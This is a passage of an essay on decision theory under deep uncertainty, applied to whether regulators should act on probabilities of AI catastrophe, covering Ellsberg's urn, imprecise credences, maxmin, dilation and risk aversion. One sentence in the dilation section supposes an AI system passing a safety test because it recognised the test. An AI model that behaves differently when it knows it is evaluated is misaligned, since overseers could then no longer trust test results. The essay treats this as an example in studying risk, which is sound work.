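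The theorem shows only that such a person acts as if they had these probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mentions the objection that the probabilities might not be the person's actual beliefs, though it says they are probably the best explanation of the choices. A bigger difficulty for regulators is that the theorem derives the probabilities from the preferences. A regulator who knew what they preferred in every conceivable case could use the theorem to find their probability for AI catastrophe, but would not need that probability to decide. In practice, as Pawitan and Lee observe, people usually assume the probabilities and values and then calculate what to prefer. Savage, who called his theory "a code of consistency for the person applying it", did not discuss how to choose the initial probabilities.

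The British statistician Dennis Lindley insisted that anyone who rejects the Bayesian conclusion should say which axiom they reject. For extinction, state independence is an obvious candidate. A million dollars is worth nothing if humanity dies out, so even someone who thought extinction likely would rather bet on survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Savage needed this axiom to infer beliefs from preferences. Without it, the same choices can fit more than one set of probabilities.

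Some people would reject continuity on the less persuasive ground that no benefit could justify any chance of extinction, however small. The encyclopedia points out that many people who say they would never accept a chance of death for $10 would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill. Societies similarly accept a tiny risk of extinction when they spend far less than they could on watching for asteroids so that they can spend the money on other things.

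### Completeness

Critics most often reject completeness, the part of the ordering axiom that requires a person to be able to compare any two acts. Pawitan and Lee grant that people may have no preference between options they have hardly thought about, but they don't expect this to matter much in statistics. Philosophers such as James Joyce and Richard Bradley think this lack of preference can be rational, because the evidence may not support any exact credence.

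Suppose a regulator can't say whether an AI catastrophe this century is more likely than drawing one of five winning tickets out of a hundred. A Bayesian may conclude that she considers the two equally likely, and so puts the catastrophe at 5%. But if she did, a sixth winning ticket would make her consider a winning draw more likely. If she still can't say with six winning tickets, or with ten, she has no view about which is more likely, which is different from considering them equally likely.

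The Bayesian can reply that she would pick a probability if she had to. But she might pick it by tossing a coin, or pick a different one tomorrow. Anthony DiGiovanni argues in *Should you go with your best guess?* (2025) that people should sometimes suspend judgement about which of two outcomes is more likely, and that the best guess someone gives when forced need not be what they ought to believe.

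Defenders of exact credences often reply that people who act on their best guesses make better decisions. DiGiovanni objects that "better" here already assumes exact probabilities, since the defenders are comparing expected values. The objection seems right for forecasts that nobody can check, such as forecasts of human extinction. When forecasts can be checked, an outsider can count who did better without assuming what anyone's credences should have been.

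*Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (Elga 2010) defends exact credences with a version of the Dutch book in which the bets come one after another. The first bet loses $10 if some hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second wins $15 if the hypothesis is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, but someone whose credence is vague enough might decline each in turn. A natural reply is that anyone who knows both bets are coming can plan to take both. Whether they should take the second bet would then depend on whether they took the first. That is awkward if they care only about money, but it seems a smaller fault than claiming to know a probability they don't know.

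Jesse Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* gives a simpler example, in which someone asks a friend how likely it is to rain tomorrow and the friend says 0.50496847. Most people would find this silly, and Clifton concludes that nearly everyone already accepts some imprecision and that the only question is how much. This doesn't quite follow, because a probability may be exact even if people can't measure it exactly, just as a table may have an exact length even though a ruler measures it only to the nearest millimetre. De Finetti admitted that exact values were a fiction, but thought it a useful one because it lets people calculate approximate conclusions from approximate premises. The fiction is harmless for rain, since people would make the same plans at 50% as at 51%. It is riskier for AI catastrophe, where 0.1% and 10% may both be defensible and would call for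 very different laws.

### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg attacked the sure-thing principle with an example about an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, choosing first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
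| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer bet I to bet II and bet IV to bet III. The chance of winning is known to be 1/3 for bet I and 2/3 for bet IV, but it could be anywhere from 0 to 2/3 for bet II and from 1/3 to 1 for bet III.

No single probability for black fits both choices. If black has probability *b*, yellow has probability 2/3 − *b*. Someone who prefers I to II must think red more likely than black, so *b* is less than 1/3. Bet IV wins with probability 2/3, and bet III with probability 1/3 + (2/3 − *b*), which is 1 − *b*. Someone who prefers IV to III must think that 2/3 is greater than 1 − *b*, which makes *b* greater than 1/3. An unusual way of valuing money can't explain the conflict, since every bet has the same prize.

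Friedman's claim is therefore false as a description of how people behave. We cannot treat people who choose I and IV as if they had assigned a probability to black. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, stressed that their behaviour was "deliberate and orderly" and followed a rule he could specify. When he offered such choices to economists and statisticians, some broke the principle cheerfully, and others did so with regret but would not change their minds. Savage was among those who broke it.

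Bayesians answer that these people are making a mistake. A yellow ball pays the same under I as under II, and the same under III as under IV, so the number of yellow balls should not affect either choice. Someone with no reason to expect more black than yellow should give each a probability of 1/3 and be indifferent between I and II, and between III and IV. Pawitan and Lee support this with another Dutch book. The fair prices of I and IV are about $33 and $67. Suppose a person who dislikes unknown chances will sell II for $30 and III for $65. A buyer can get both for $95 and is certain to collect $100, because one of them must win.

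But the seller priced each bet separately, and disliked each because its chance was unknown. Together the bets pay a certain $100, which no sensible person would sell for $95. The Dutch book works only if the price of a package must equal the sum of the prices of its parts, and someone who dislikes unknown chances denies that it must. Pawitan and Lee concede that when the bets are on separate draws, it isn't obvious that the common choices break the sure-thing principle.

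The Bayesian reply is stronger for policy than for games, because a government makes many decisions that depend on the same event. If its research budget makes sense only when the probability of AI catastrophe is below 0.1%, and its licensing rules make sense only when that probability is above 5%, the government would probably do better to change one of them.

### Sunstein's dogs

A probability inferred from a person's choices may still be a bad one to act on. Elster said this about the political scientist's probability for Norwegian democracy, and Sunstein makes the same point with his two Labrador retrievers. The dogs make decisions about cars, strangers and mysterious noises. An observer could infer from those decisions how likely the dogs think various dangers are, but that wouldn't show that the dogs never face uncertainty. Knight, as Sunstein reads him, was writing about objective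 probabilities, which can't be inferred from a dog's choices or a regulator's.

One Bayesian reply is that there are no objective probabilities of the kind Sunstein wants. Savage thought personal probability was the only kind science needed. De Finetti thought that when people call a probability objective, they mean only that their opinions agree. On this view, even a coin toss lacks the kind of probability Sunstein asks for. But Rawls and Gardiner made their rules for people who lack good grounds for assigning a probability, and there are such people whatever "objective" means. Even by de Finetti's test, AI catastrophe has no objective probability, because opinions about it do not agree.

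The philosopher Huw Price gives a more practical answer in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He argues that people managing risks commonly have to extract imprecise and contested probabilities from experts' judgements, and that they have no alternative when doing nothing is one of the options. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*. In January 1986, engineers at Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the seals in the booster rockets fail, though they had no large statistical trials to support the warning. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman later found that NASA's management had aimed for a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per launch, while the engineers he surveyed put it at about 1 in 100.

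The *Challenger* case is a good answer to anyone who would ignore a probability merely because no frequency supports it, but a weaker one to Elster and Sunstein. As Price acknowledges, the expertise in that case was unusually clear, because the engineers had designed the system whose failure they predicted. Their warning deserved attention because of what they knew about the seals, not because someone could have got a number out of them. Price thinks the shuttle and AI cases differ only in degree. That may be so, but the difference could be very large, depending on how good the grounds for AI forecasts are.

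### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

People have also used uncertainty to argue against precaution. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen pointed out that nobody had much idea where printing or fossil fuels would lead when they were new, and argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI either. He wrote that the right response to predictions of extinction is "radical agnosticism", on which all specific scenarios are "pretty unlikely". From this starting point, which is close to the trigger condition, he concluded that society should go ahead with AI, nearly the opposite of Gardiner's conclusion.

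The blogger Scott Alexander answered within days, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). The fallacy is to argue that because nobody knows what will happen, everything will be fine. He asks readers to imagine that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what was going to happen next, and few people would find that uncertainty reassuring.

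Alexander looked for a better argument in Cowen's essay and rejected three candidates. The first relies on base rates, but people can choose past cases to suit either side. The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible futures, so its chance is about 1%. But those futures needn't be equally likely. The starship's crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, and thinking of more possibilities doesn't make them any less dangerous. The third is that anything unproven has no chance of happening. He says doctors made this mistake early in the coronavirus pandemic, when they took a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as grounds to relax.

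Cowen's agnosticism is less thorough than it sounds. Someone who calls extinction a "distant possibility" has already judged it improbable, and can't also claim that no probability can be assigned. One reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* similarly argued that radical uncertainty about the safety of AI should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic.

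But Alexander passes over another part of Cowen's essay. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because the relative calm of recent decades is ending anyway and a society that turns AI down will face other dangers without its help. Anyone who applies maximin to AI has to show that holding back has a tolerable worst outcome. Cowen denies that it does, and his argument doesn't depend on extinction being improbable. However, he asserts this more than he argues for it, and he says little about whether those other dangers are as bad as extinction.

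A year later, Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defended probabilities for one-off events more generally. He argues that percentages communicate better than words. For example, a human landing on Pluto by 2050 and one in the Andromeda galaxy by then are both "very unlikely", but not equally so. He also points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent record, and argues that an oil trader who relied on their figures would do better than one who guessed. If someone insists that such a figure isn't really a probability, Alexander suggests calling it a "shmrobability" and using it the same way. His own figure for AI destroying all humans before 2100 was 20%.

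These arguments are a good defence of naming numbers. But Alexander also says that a probability does not describe how much the person giving it knows, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence is behind a number can ask. Under reading (d), on which no available number is reliable enough for public action, whether the trigger condition is met depends on how much evidence there is. Samotsvety would cite its forecasting record, but a record on impeachments doesn't automatically extend to extinction, and Alexander accepts that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than probabilities about politics.

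### Why insufficient reason does not help

A Bayesian could use a rule that assigns a probability even when there is no evidence. Alexander does this when he says that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. His example is whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words he made up. His rule is the Principle of Insufficient Reason, which Sunstein called arbitrary.

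The probability that the principle of indifference assigns depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. An AI catastrophe gets 50% if the possibilities are catastrophe and no catastrophe, but a third if they are catastrophe, great prosperity and something in between. Alexander objected to giving extinction 1% on the grounds that there are a hundred scenarios, because the scenarios need not be equally likely. The same objection applies to the two possibilities behind his 50%.

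Applying the rule to one statement at a time even leads to a Dutch book. Someone who knows nothing about bloxors would have to give 50% each to the statements that they are entirely red, entirely blue, and entirely yellow. At those credences, bets that pay $1 on each statement would cost $1.50 in total. At most one of them can win, so the person would lose at least $0.50.

Savage's followers don't need the principle, because his theorem allows any consistent starting probabilities. That makes 0.001% and 40% equally acceptable starting points for AI catastrophe. Bayesians usually add that people who start far apart will move closer together as they see the same evidence. This happens quickly with coins, because anyone can toss them again. But Savage admitted that some pairs of reasonable opinions would stay apart even after a programme of observation. With extinction, the most informative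 observation would also come too late for anyone to use.

Alexander's better answer is that nobody is totally ignorant about AI. People know that the world has lasted a very long time and that most technologies don't destroy it. They also know that AI is more likely to be dangerous than a new way of cracking walnuts. Almost everyone would therefore reject 50% as a default. But this answer relies on evidence rather than on a rule for ignorance, so anyone who gives it has to show how far the evidence narrows the possibilities.

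### Allowing for what a model leaves out

Two people with the same evidence and arguments may report different probabilities because they make different allowances for what they might have missed. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes people who report what their own model of the world implies from people who first adjust for possible flaws and gaps in it. The gaps can be large. Someone asked 200 years ago which science would be advancing fastest in 2023 could hardly have answered computer science. A person who sees almost no way for humanity to survive AI might report a 90% chance of catastrophe without adjusting. Ngo says the same person might reasonably report 10%, 50% or 90% after adjusting.

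Ngo suggests giving three figures, one for catastrophe, one for no catastrophe and one for Knightian uncertainty. Suppose someone gives 25%, 15% and 60%. If they can say nothing more about the 60%, the chance of catastrophe could be anywhere from 25% to 85%. In practice, he says, people usually add the third figure to whichever side they think doesn't have the burden of proof, a habit he calls "pretty unprincipled". One reader objected that doubting a pessimistic model makes catastrophe less likely only if there are independent reasons to be optimistic.

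Ngo thinks people can estimate Knightian uncertainty from how long they have studied a subject and how many of their predictions have come true. He also thinks it seldom changes what anyone should do, because people can't plan for possibilities they can't conceive of. This may be right for a researcher choosing a project, but the size of the third figure matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether a narrowed precautionary principle applies.

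### Expected value as a case for caution

The Bayesian reply shows that the trigger condition is not met under reading (a), that nobody can name a number. It does not show that a frequency or a tested theory supports the number, or that the number is good enough to act on. Bayesians who follow Savage concede reading (c), that the evidence does not single out one number, because they allow two reasonable people with the same evidence to have different probabilities.

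Bayesians can still argue that maximin would be the wrong response, however poor the numbers are. Suppose one option yields 0 in the first scenario and 10 in the second, and another yields 1 in both. Maximin selects the second option, because its worst outcome is 1. Now add a windfall of 5 to both options in the first scenario. The first option then yields 5 and 10, and the second yields 6 and 1. Maximin now selects the first option, although the windfall is the same whichever option the person takes. This violates an axiom closely related to the sure-thing principle. A defender of Gardiner's rule can reply that all these outcomes are tolerable, so Rawls's conditions don't hold and the rule doesn't apply. Sunstein surveyed formal arguments of this kind and found that they had not ruled maximin out.

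A Bayesian who rejects maximin may still want strong precautions. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and he suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from an AI that could cause human extinction. Because wrongly dismissing the danger would be so harmful, he puts the heavier burden of proof on those who want to dismiss it.

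How much precaution this justifies depends on the probability. Suppose that stopping an AI project would remove a danger to all 8 billion people alive, but would delay medical advances that would have saved 10 million lives. Counting only those lives, stopping the project saves more than it loses if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.125%. A regulator who puts the probability at 1% should expect stopping the project to save 80 million lives, eight times as many as the delay would lose. A colleague with the same values who puts it at one in a million should expect to save only 8,000, and would let the project go ahead.

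## Acting on a range of probabilities

A regulator who cannot choose between 0.2% and 4% might still say that the chance of an AI catastrophe is between 0.1% and 5%. This is an imprecise credence, a belief expressed as a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. It is a middle position between insisting on an exact probability and saying that there is none. Decision theorists have worked out several rules for acting on it.

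### Sets of probabilities

Elga rejects imprecise credences, but he gives a good example of why people want them. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics on how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, and no obvious list of possibilities to treat as equally likely. A range such as 10% to 80% seems to fit the evidence better than 54% does. More intelligence wouldn't obviously help, because the problem is the limited evidence.

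The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) represents a belief of this kind as a set of probability functions, which it compares to a committee. Each member gives every proposition an exact probability and obeys the usual rules. The lower probability of a proposition is the smallest number any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. If the members' figures for catastrophe run from 0.38% to 3%, those for no catastrophe run from 97% to 99.62%. When new evidence arrives, each member updates separately, as a Bayesian would.

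The range leaves out some of what the committee believes. In Ellsberg's urn, black and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 2/3, but every member's probabilities for the two colours add up to 2/3, and the two ranges alone don't show this. An imprecise credence also differs from an exact one that a person holds but can't quite identify. No exact probability for black, even a hidden one, would justify both of the choices that most people make in Ellsberg's experiment.

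Ranges can arise even when all the inputs are exact. Suppose a catastrophe requires both that somebody builds a sufficiently powerful AI system and that the safety methods available at the time are inadequate. A regulator puts the first at 50% and the second at 3%. She can multiply them to get 1.5% only if the two are independent. If she knows nothing about how they are related, the chance of both could be anything from 0 to 3%. In general, for two events with probabilities *a* and *b*, the probability of both lies between the larger of 0 and *a* + *b* − 1 and the smaller of *a* and *b*.

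A range of probabilities can be wide because evidence is scarce or because it conflicts. The range for a coin nobody has tossed is wide because there is little evidence about the coin. If two equally reliable witnesses then say that it favours opposite sides, there is more evidence, but the range is still wide because they disagree. A wide range for AI catastrophe could similarly come from too little research or from a lot of research that points in different directions.

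### The maxmin rule

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; final version 1989) proposed the best-known rule for acting on a set of probabilities. They began with a variant of Ellsberg's experiment, in which one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People don't mind which colour they bet on, but they prefer the first urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler suggested that someone with too little information about the second urn considers a set of probabilities and values each bet at the lowest expected value that any of them gives. If those probabilities of red range from 30% to 70%, a bet that pays $100 on either colour is worth $30 with the second urn and $50 with the first.

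Under the maxmin expected utility rule, the decision-maker finds the lowest expected value of each option across the set of probabilities and chooses the option for which this is highest. In symbols, the value of an option *f* is the minimum of E<sub>P</sub>[*u*(*f*)] over all *P* in the set, where *u* measures how good each outcome is.

Like Savage, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from axioms about preferences. They kept completeness, the axiom that philosophers most often reject, so a person who follows the rule can always compare two options. They weakened the counterpart of the sure-thing principle and added an axiom of uncertainty aversion. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn. If a fair coin decides which of the two bets they get, they will win with probability 50% whatever the proportions of red and black. The axiom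 requires them to like this hedge at least as much as either bet. Anyone whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if by maxmin over some set of probabilities. The set comes from the preferences, as the single probability does in Savage's theorem, so it may be wide because the person is cautious, even if the evidence would support a narrower one.

To apply the rule to AI, suppose that proceeding with a project yields 10 if it turns out safe and −1000 if it ends in catastrophe, while holding back yields 0 either way. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, the expected value of proceeding is 10(1 − *p*) − 1000*p*, or 10 − 1010*p*. This is zero when *p* is 10/1010, so the break-even probability is about 1%.

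Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 include 0.38% and 3%. If a regulator uses these as the ends of her range, proceeding has an expected value of about +6 at 0.38% and about −20 at 3%. If she follows maxmin, she compares −20 with the 0 she gets from holding back, and holds back.

If she can't rule out any probability, the range runs from 0 to 1, and the lowest expected value of proceeding is −1000, the value of the catastrophe. Maxmin expected utility is then the same as plain maximin. Stewart (2024) points out in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that the rule also becomes ordinary expected value when the range contains only one probability. Maxmin expected utility therefore covers every case with the same rule, so nobody has to choose the cutoff that the trigger condition seemed to need between ranges narrow enough for expected value and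 ranges wide enough for maximin.

People who find this too pessimistic can give some weight to the favourable end of the range. Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, describes a rule called α-maximin, which gives the highest expected value a weight of α and the lowest a weight of 1 − α. (Some writers attach α to the lowest instead.) In the example, proceeding is worth about −14 with an α of 0.25 and about −7 with an α of 0.5. The regulator would proceed only if α were above about 0.77, so even a fairly optimistic regulator could hold back.

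In this example, though, both rules amount to picking one probability from the range. The maxmin regulator acts as if *p* were 3%, and a regulator using an α of 0.5 acts as if it were 1.69%, the midpoint. Elga objects to midpoint rules on this ground, arguing that if the evidence doesn't settle an exact probability, it would be strange for it to settle an exact price for every bet. An opponent who would have disputed a Bayesian's probability can also dispute the upper end of the maxmin regulator's range. If he persuades her to lower it from 3% to 0.9%, she should proceed.

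### Where the break-even probability falls

The table gives the expected value of proceeding at each end of four ranges.

| Range for catastrophe | At the lower end | At the upper end | Choice under maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.5% | +9.0 | +5.0 | proceed |
| 0.38% to 3% | +6.2 | −20.3 | hold back |
| 1.5% to 3% | −5.2 | −20.3 | hold back |
| 0% to 100% | +10 | −1000 | hold back |

The first and third ranges don't contain the break-even probability, so within each, expected value favors the same choice no matter which number is right, which nobody can say. Even when a range does contain the break-even probability, the stakes may be small. With a range of 0.9% to 1.1%, the expected value of proceeding runs from about +0.9 to −1.1, so neither choice could be much of a mistake.

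Sunstein recommends a method of this kind, break-even analysis, when uncertainty is bounded. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it, even if they have no idea where in that range the benefits fall. If a new technology costs $500 million and yields between $600 million and $500 billion, they shouldn't ban it. He says the method fails under pure Knightian uncertainty, as with a technology that has $900 million in benefits and a wide range of very serious harms that can't be assigned probabilities.

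But break-even analysis needs more than bounds to settle what to do. It works in his first two cases because even the lowest possible benefit exceeds the cost. A range of 0.38% to 3% is quite narrow by the standards of AI forecasts, but the break-even probability lies inside it, so the analysis can't settle the decision.

The break-even probability also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. It equals *b*/(*b* + *L*), where *b* is the gain from proceeding and *L* is the loss from catastrophe. If the catastrophe counts as −1,000,000 instead of −1000, break-even falls to 0.001%, and every probability from 0.38% to 3% favours holding back. If it counts as only −100, break-even rises to about 9%, and every probability in the range favours proceeding. Two people with the same evidence and range can therefore disagree about whether the missing probability matters. Someone who counts all future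 generations among the losses from extinction will often find that expected value already supports holding back, without a narrowed precautionary principle.

Holding back yields 0 in the example, which makes precaution look safer than it may be. Cowen argued that a society that rejects AI will face other dangers without its help. Suppose AI would prevent another disaster worth −1000, which has a probability between 0 and 5% without AI. The lowest expected value of holding back is then −50, against −20 for proceeding, so a regulator who follows maxmin should proceed. Maxmin favours caution about AI only if holding back has the higher minimum expected value.

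A third option can also change the answer. Suppose a smaller deployment yields 6 if it is safe and limits the loss in a catastrophe to −100. Its expected value is 6 − 106*p*, which runs from about +5.6 at 0.38% to +2.8 at 3%. Maxmin expected utility now selects the smaller deployment, because its lowest expected value is higher than those of the other two options, 0 and −20. Plain maximin would still select holding back, since −100 is worse than 0. Knowing only that *p* is at most 3% can therefore change the decision, and a regulator who treated the probability as missing would ignore that bound.

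Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, argues that people who lack exact probabilities should aim for robustness, not avoid unknown chances for their own sake. The smaller deployment is robust in the ordinary sense, because it does fairly well at every probability in the range. Its robustness depends on being able to limit the damage, though, and for some AI systems nobody may know how to do that.

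### Elga's two bets

Elga's main argument against imprecise credences uses the two bets described earlier. Together they guarantee a gain of $5, but someone with an imprecise credence might decline each in turn. Elga argues that no rule for acting on a range of probabilities solves this problem. Some rules permit the person to decline both bets, which he thinks is plainly irrational. A rule that uses the midpoint of the range would have them accept at least one bet, but only because they would be acting on an exact number.

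He also considers letting each choice narrow the range. Someone who assigns a range of probabilities to rain might be free to wear either an uncomfortable poncho or a suede jacket. On this proposal, putting on the poncho would make them more confident of rain, although the choice gives them no evidence about the weather.

In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) later conceded that the maxmin rule escapes his argument, which involves two bets offered in sequence. The first bet loses $10 if the hypothesis is true and wins $15 if it is false, and the second does the opposite. Suppose someone puts the probability of the hypothesis between 10% and 80%. The lowest expected value is −$5 for the first bet alone and −$7.50 for the second alone, so a maxmin chooser offered only one of them would decline it. But if she knows that both are coming, she can see that after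 taking the first she will also take the second, because together they guarantee her $5. If she declines the first, she will decline the second too and end up with nothing, so she takes the first bet.

Governments should therefore consider decisions together. A government with a wide range of probabilities for AI catastrophe might reject both a safety programme that is worthwhile only if AI is dangerous and an investment programme that is worthwhile only if AI is safe, because each has a bad worst case on its own. Adopting both might leave the country better off whether AI is dangerous or safe.

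Chandler also replied to Elga, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that some rules for imprecise credences forbid declining both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the more basic point that even if every rule for acting on a range had some flaw, it wouldn't follow that the evidence supports an exact number. People who can't rank two very different goods, such as a career and a friendship, get into similar trouble when they make a series of choices, but few would conclude that everyone must be able to rank all goods exactly. This seems right, because Elga's argument is about what it takes to choose well. A regulator who adopts an exact probability to choose consistently doesn't learn anything about AI by doing so.

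### When learning widens the range

The maxmin rule has a drawback of its own, which comes from dilation. The philosopher Roger White described a case in which someone writes a claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The heads and tails markings are painted over so that a player can't tell which side is heads. The player knows nothing about the claim, and before the toss her probability for heads is exactly 50%.

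The coin lands with the claim facing up. It has landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so her probability for heads must now equal her probability for the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Her range would have been just as wide if the denial had landed face up, so she knew before looking that her probability for heads would go from an exact number to the full range from 0 to 1.

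White took this as a sign that something is wrong with imprecise credences. Defenders answer that the writing on the coin is relevant evidence, but the player doesn't know whether it favours heads or tails. A committee member who is sure of the claim concludes that the coin landed heads, and one who is sure of the denial concludes that it landed tails. Neither has reasoned badly, and real people with those opinions would disagree in the same way. A regulator is in a similar position if she can't tell whether an AI system passed a safety test because it is safe or because it recognised the test. The result might reasonably lower some members' probability of catastrophe and raise others'.

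This answer makes dilation less mysterious but leaves the practical problem. Suppose the player can pay $40 for a bet that wins $100 on heads. Before looking at the coin, she values the bet at $10 and would take it. After looking, whichever side is up, the bet's lowest expected value is −$40 and she would refuse it. If she foresees this, she should be willing to pay nearly $10 not to look. As Elga notes, the maxmin rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. Someone with exact credences who maximises expected value never has to, because free information can't make their choices worse on average.

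Advocates of precaution often defend it as a way to allow time for research. Because of dilation, research need not narrow the range of probabilities, and might even widen a range that favoured one policy until it includes the break-even probability. That isn't a reason to avoid research, since most evidence is not like White's coin. But a government shouldn't promise that a pause will end the uncertainty that justified it.

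A range from 0 to 1 has the opposite problem, which philosophers call belief inertia. Only evidence that settles the matter can narrow it. The committee includes members who start arbitrarily close to certain that a catastrophe will happen, so however reassuring the evidence is, some of them will remain unconvinced. Evidence that is a thousand times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't would shift a range of 1%–99% to about 0.001%–9%, but it would leave the range from 0 to 1 unchanged.

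The statistician Peter Walley accepted this as a consequence of starting from complete ignorance, and noted that even slightly narrower ranges can lead to reasonable conclusions. This consequence is a strong reason not to claim pure Knightian uncertainty about AI. A regulator who started with the range from 0 to 1 and followed maxmin would have to hold back after any amount of reassuring but inconclusive evidence, so a precaution meant to be temporary would never end.

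### Buchak's distinction

People who follow maxmin expected utility are cautious because they don't know the probabilities. People may also be cautious because they give more weight to bad outcomes, even if they know the probabilities exactly. The philosopher Lara Buchak separates these two attitudes, which economists call ambiguity aversion and risk aversion, and argues in *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) that risk aversion is a better foundation for precautionary principles.

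Buchak's formal theory starts from another way of calculating expected value. Someone who proceeds in the AI example is certain to get at least −1000 and has a probability of 1 − *p* of getting 1010 more. Ordinary expected value multiplies the 1010 by that probability. In her risk-weighted version, a person may multiply it by a smaller number, such as the square of the probability, so that an 80% chance of an improvement counts for only 64%. With the square, the value of proceeding is −1000 + 1010(1 − *p*)².

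Suppose everyone agrees that *p* is exactly 0.7%. Proceeding has an ordinary expected value of +2.9 but a risk-weighted value of −4.1, so a regulator with this attitude holds back. Her break-even probability is about 0.5%, half what it is under ordinary expected value. If she used the tenth power instead of the square, it would be about 0.1%. She doesn't need to show that the probability is missing, so the dispute over the trigger condition doesn't affect her decision. She can also be averse to unknown probabilities, since the two attitudes are independent. Buchak combines them by calculating a risk-weighted value for each probability in the range.

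Buchak argues that risk aversion identifies the ethical facts that ought to matter to supporters of the precautionary principle. An example makes this plausible. If scientists discovered that the chance of catastrophe was exactly 0.7%, an advocate of precaution who had relied entirely on the probability being unknown would have to drop her objection to the project, even though it was still just as capable of killing people. Most advocates would probably say that they had been worried about the deaths all along.

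Justifying precaution by risk aversion also has drawbacks. It brings back the dispute about numbers, since a regulator with a break-even probability of 0.5% has to show that the true probability of catastrophe is higher. Somebody also has to decide how risk-averse a government should be on behalf of its citizens, and the square and the tenth power give very different answers. If holding back could also end in disaster, the same risk aversion would count against holding back.

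### Precaution and trade-offs

Some formal objections to precaution apply even under deep uncertainty, although some defenders of precaution think such uncertainty protects it. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson proved that certain precautionary rules contradict other reasonable principles of choice. Critics answered that he had assumed people can always compare the likelihoods of two events and the values of two outcomes, which they often can't do in the cases where precaution matters. Stewart proves versions of Peterson's results without those assumptions.

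His first result concerns a rule based only on the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose two AI policies each have a 2% chance of catastrophe. Under the first, the catastrophe would probably be human extinction, and under the second, a collapse from which people could recover. Both policies are acceptable under the rule, since their total chances are equal. But if collapse is better than extinction, anyone who prefers bad outcomes to be less likely, other things being equal, should accept only the second. A defender of the rule can avoid this conflict fairly easily by giving up the claim that equal chances make two policies equally acceptable.

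The second result is harder to avoid. It concerns a rule that forbids an option if it is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause a catastrophe, provided that neither chance is negligible and the catastrophes are equally bad. Suppose one policy has a 1% chance of catastrophe, a 98% chance of modest progress and a 1% chance of ending most diseases. A second policy has chances of 3%, 1% and 96% for the same outcomes. If 3% counts as sufficiently more than 1%, the rule forbids the second policy. Anyone who would accept that policy, or any other trade-off of this form, has to reject the rule.

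The contradiction follows almost immediately, because the second assumption is that the rule has an exception. The result is informative because the opponent needs to assume so little. Defenders can still refuse every such trade-off, but they can't justify refusing merely by saying that the probabilities are inexact or that the outcomes are hard to compare.

Stewart suggests using trade-offs first and precaution second. The decision-maker keeps only the options that have the highest expected value under at least one probability in the set, then applies maxmin to them. Suppose the choice is between proceeding and holding back. If the range is 0.38% to 3%, both options remain after the first step and maxmin selects holding back. If the range is 0.1% to 0.5%, only proceeding remains. If the smaller deployment is also available and the range is 0.38% to 3%, the first step eliminates holding back,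 because at every probability in that range one of the other two options has a higher expected value.

The philosopher Paul Bartha and his co-authors have proposed the reverse order, in which people avoid catastrophe first and consider expected value only afterwards. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid proceeding even if its chance of catastrophe were 0.1%, or one in a billion, as long as holding back carried no chance of catastrophe.

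## Calling a threat credible without giving it a probability

With enough imagination, one can find at least a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe in almost anything people do. For example, television signals leak into space and might attract aliens who destroy the Earth. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, adapts this story from Elster and asks whether it should count against broadcasting *The Simpsons*. Precautions can also be imagined to end in catastrophe. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a depression, bring militarists to power and lead to nuclear war. Maximin gives no weight to how far-fetched an outcome is, so a rule built on it needs some way to exclude such stories.

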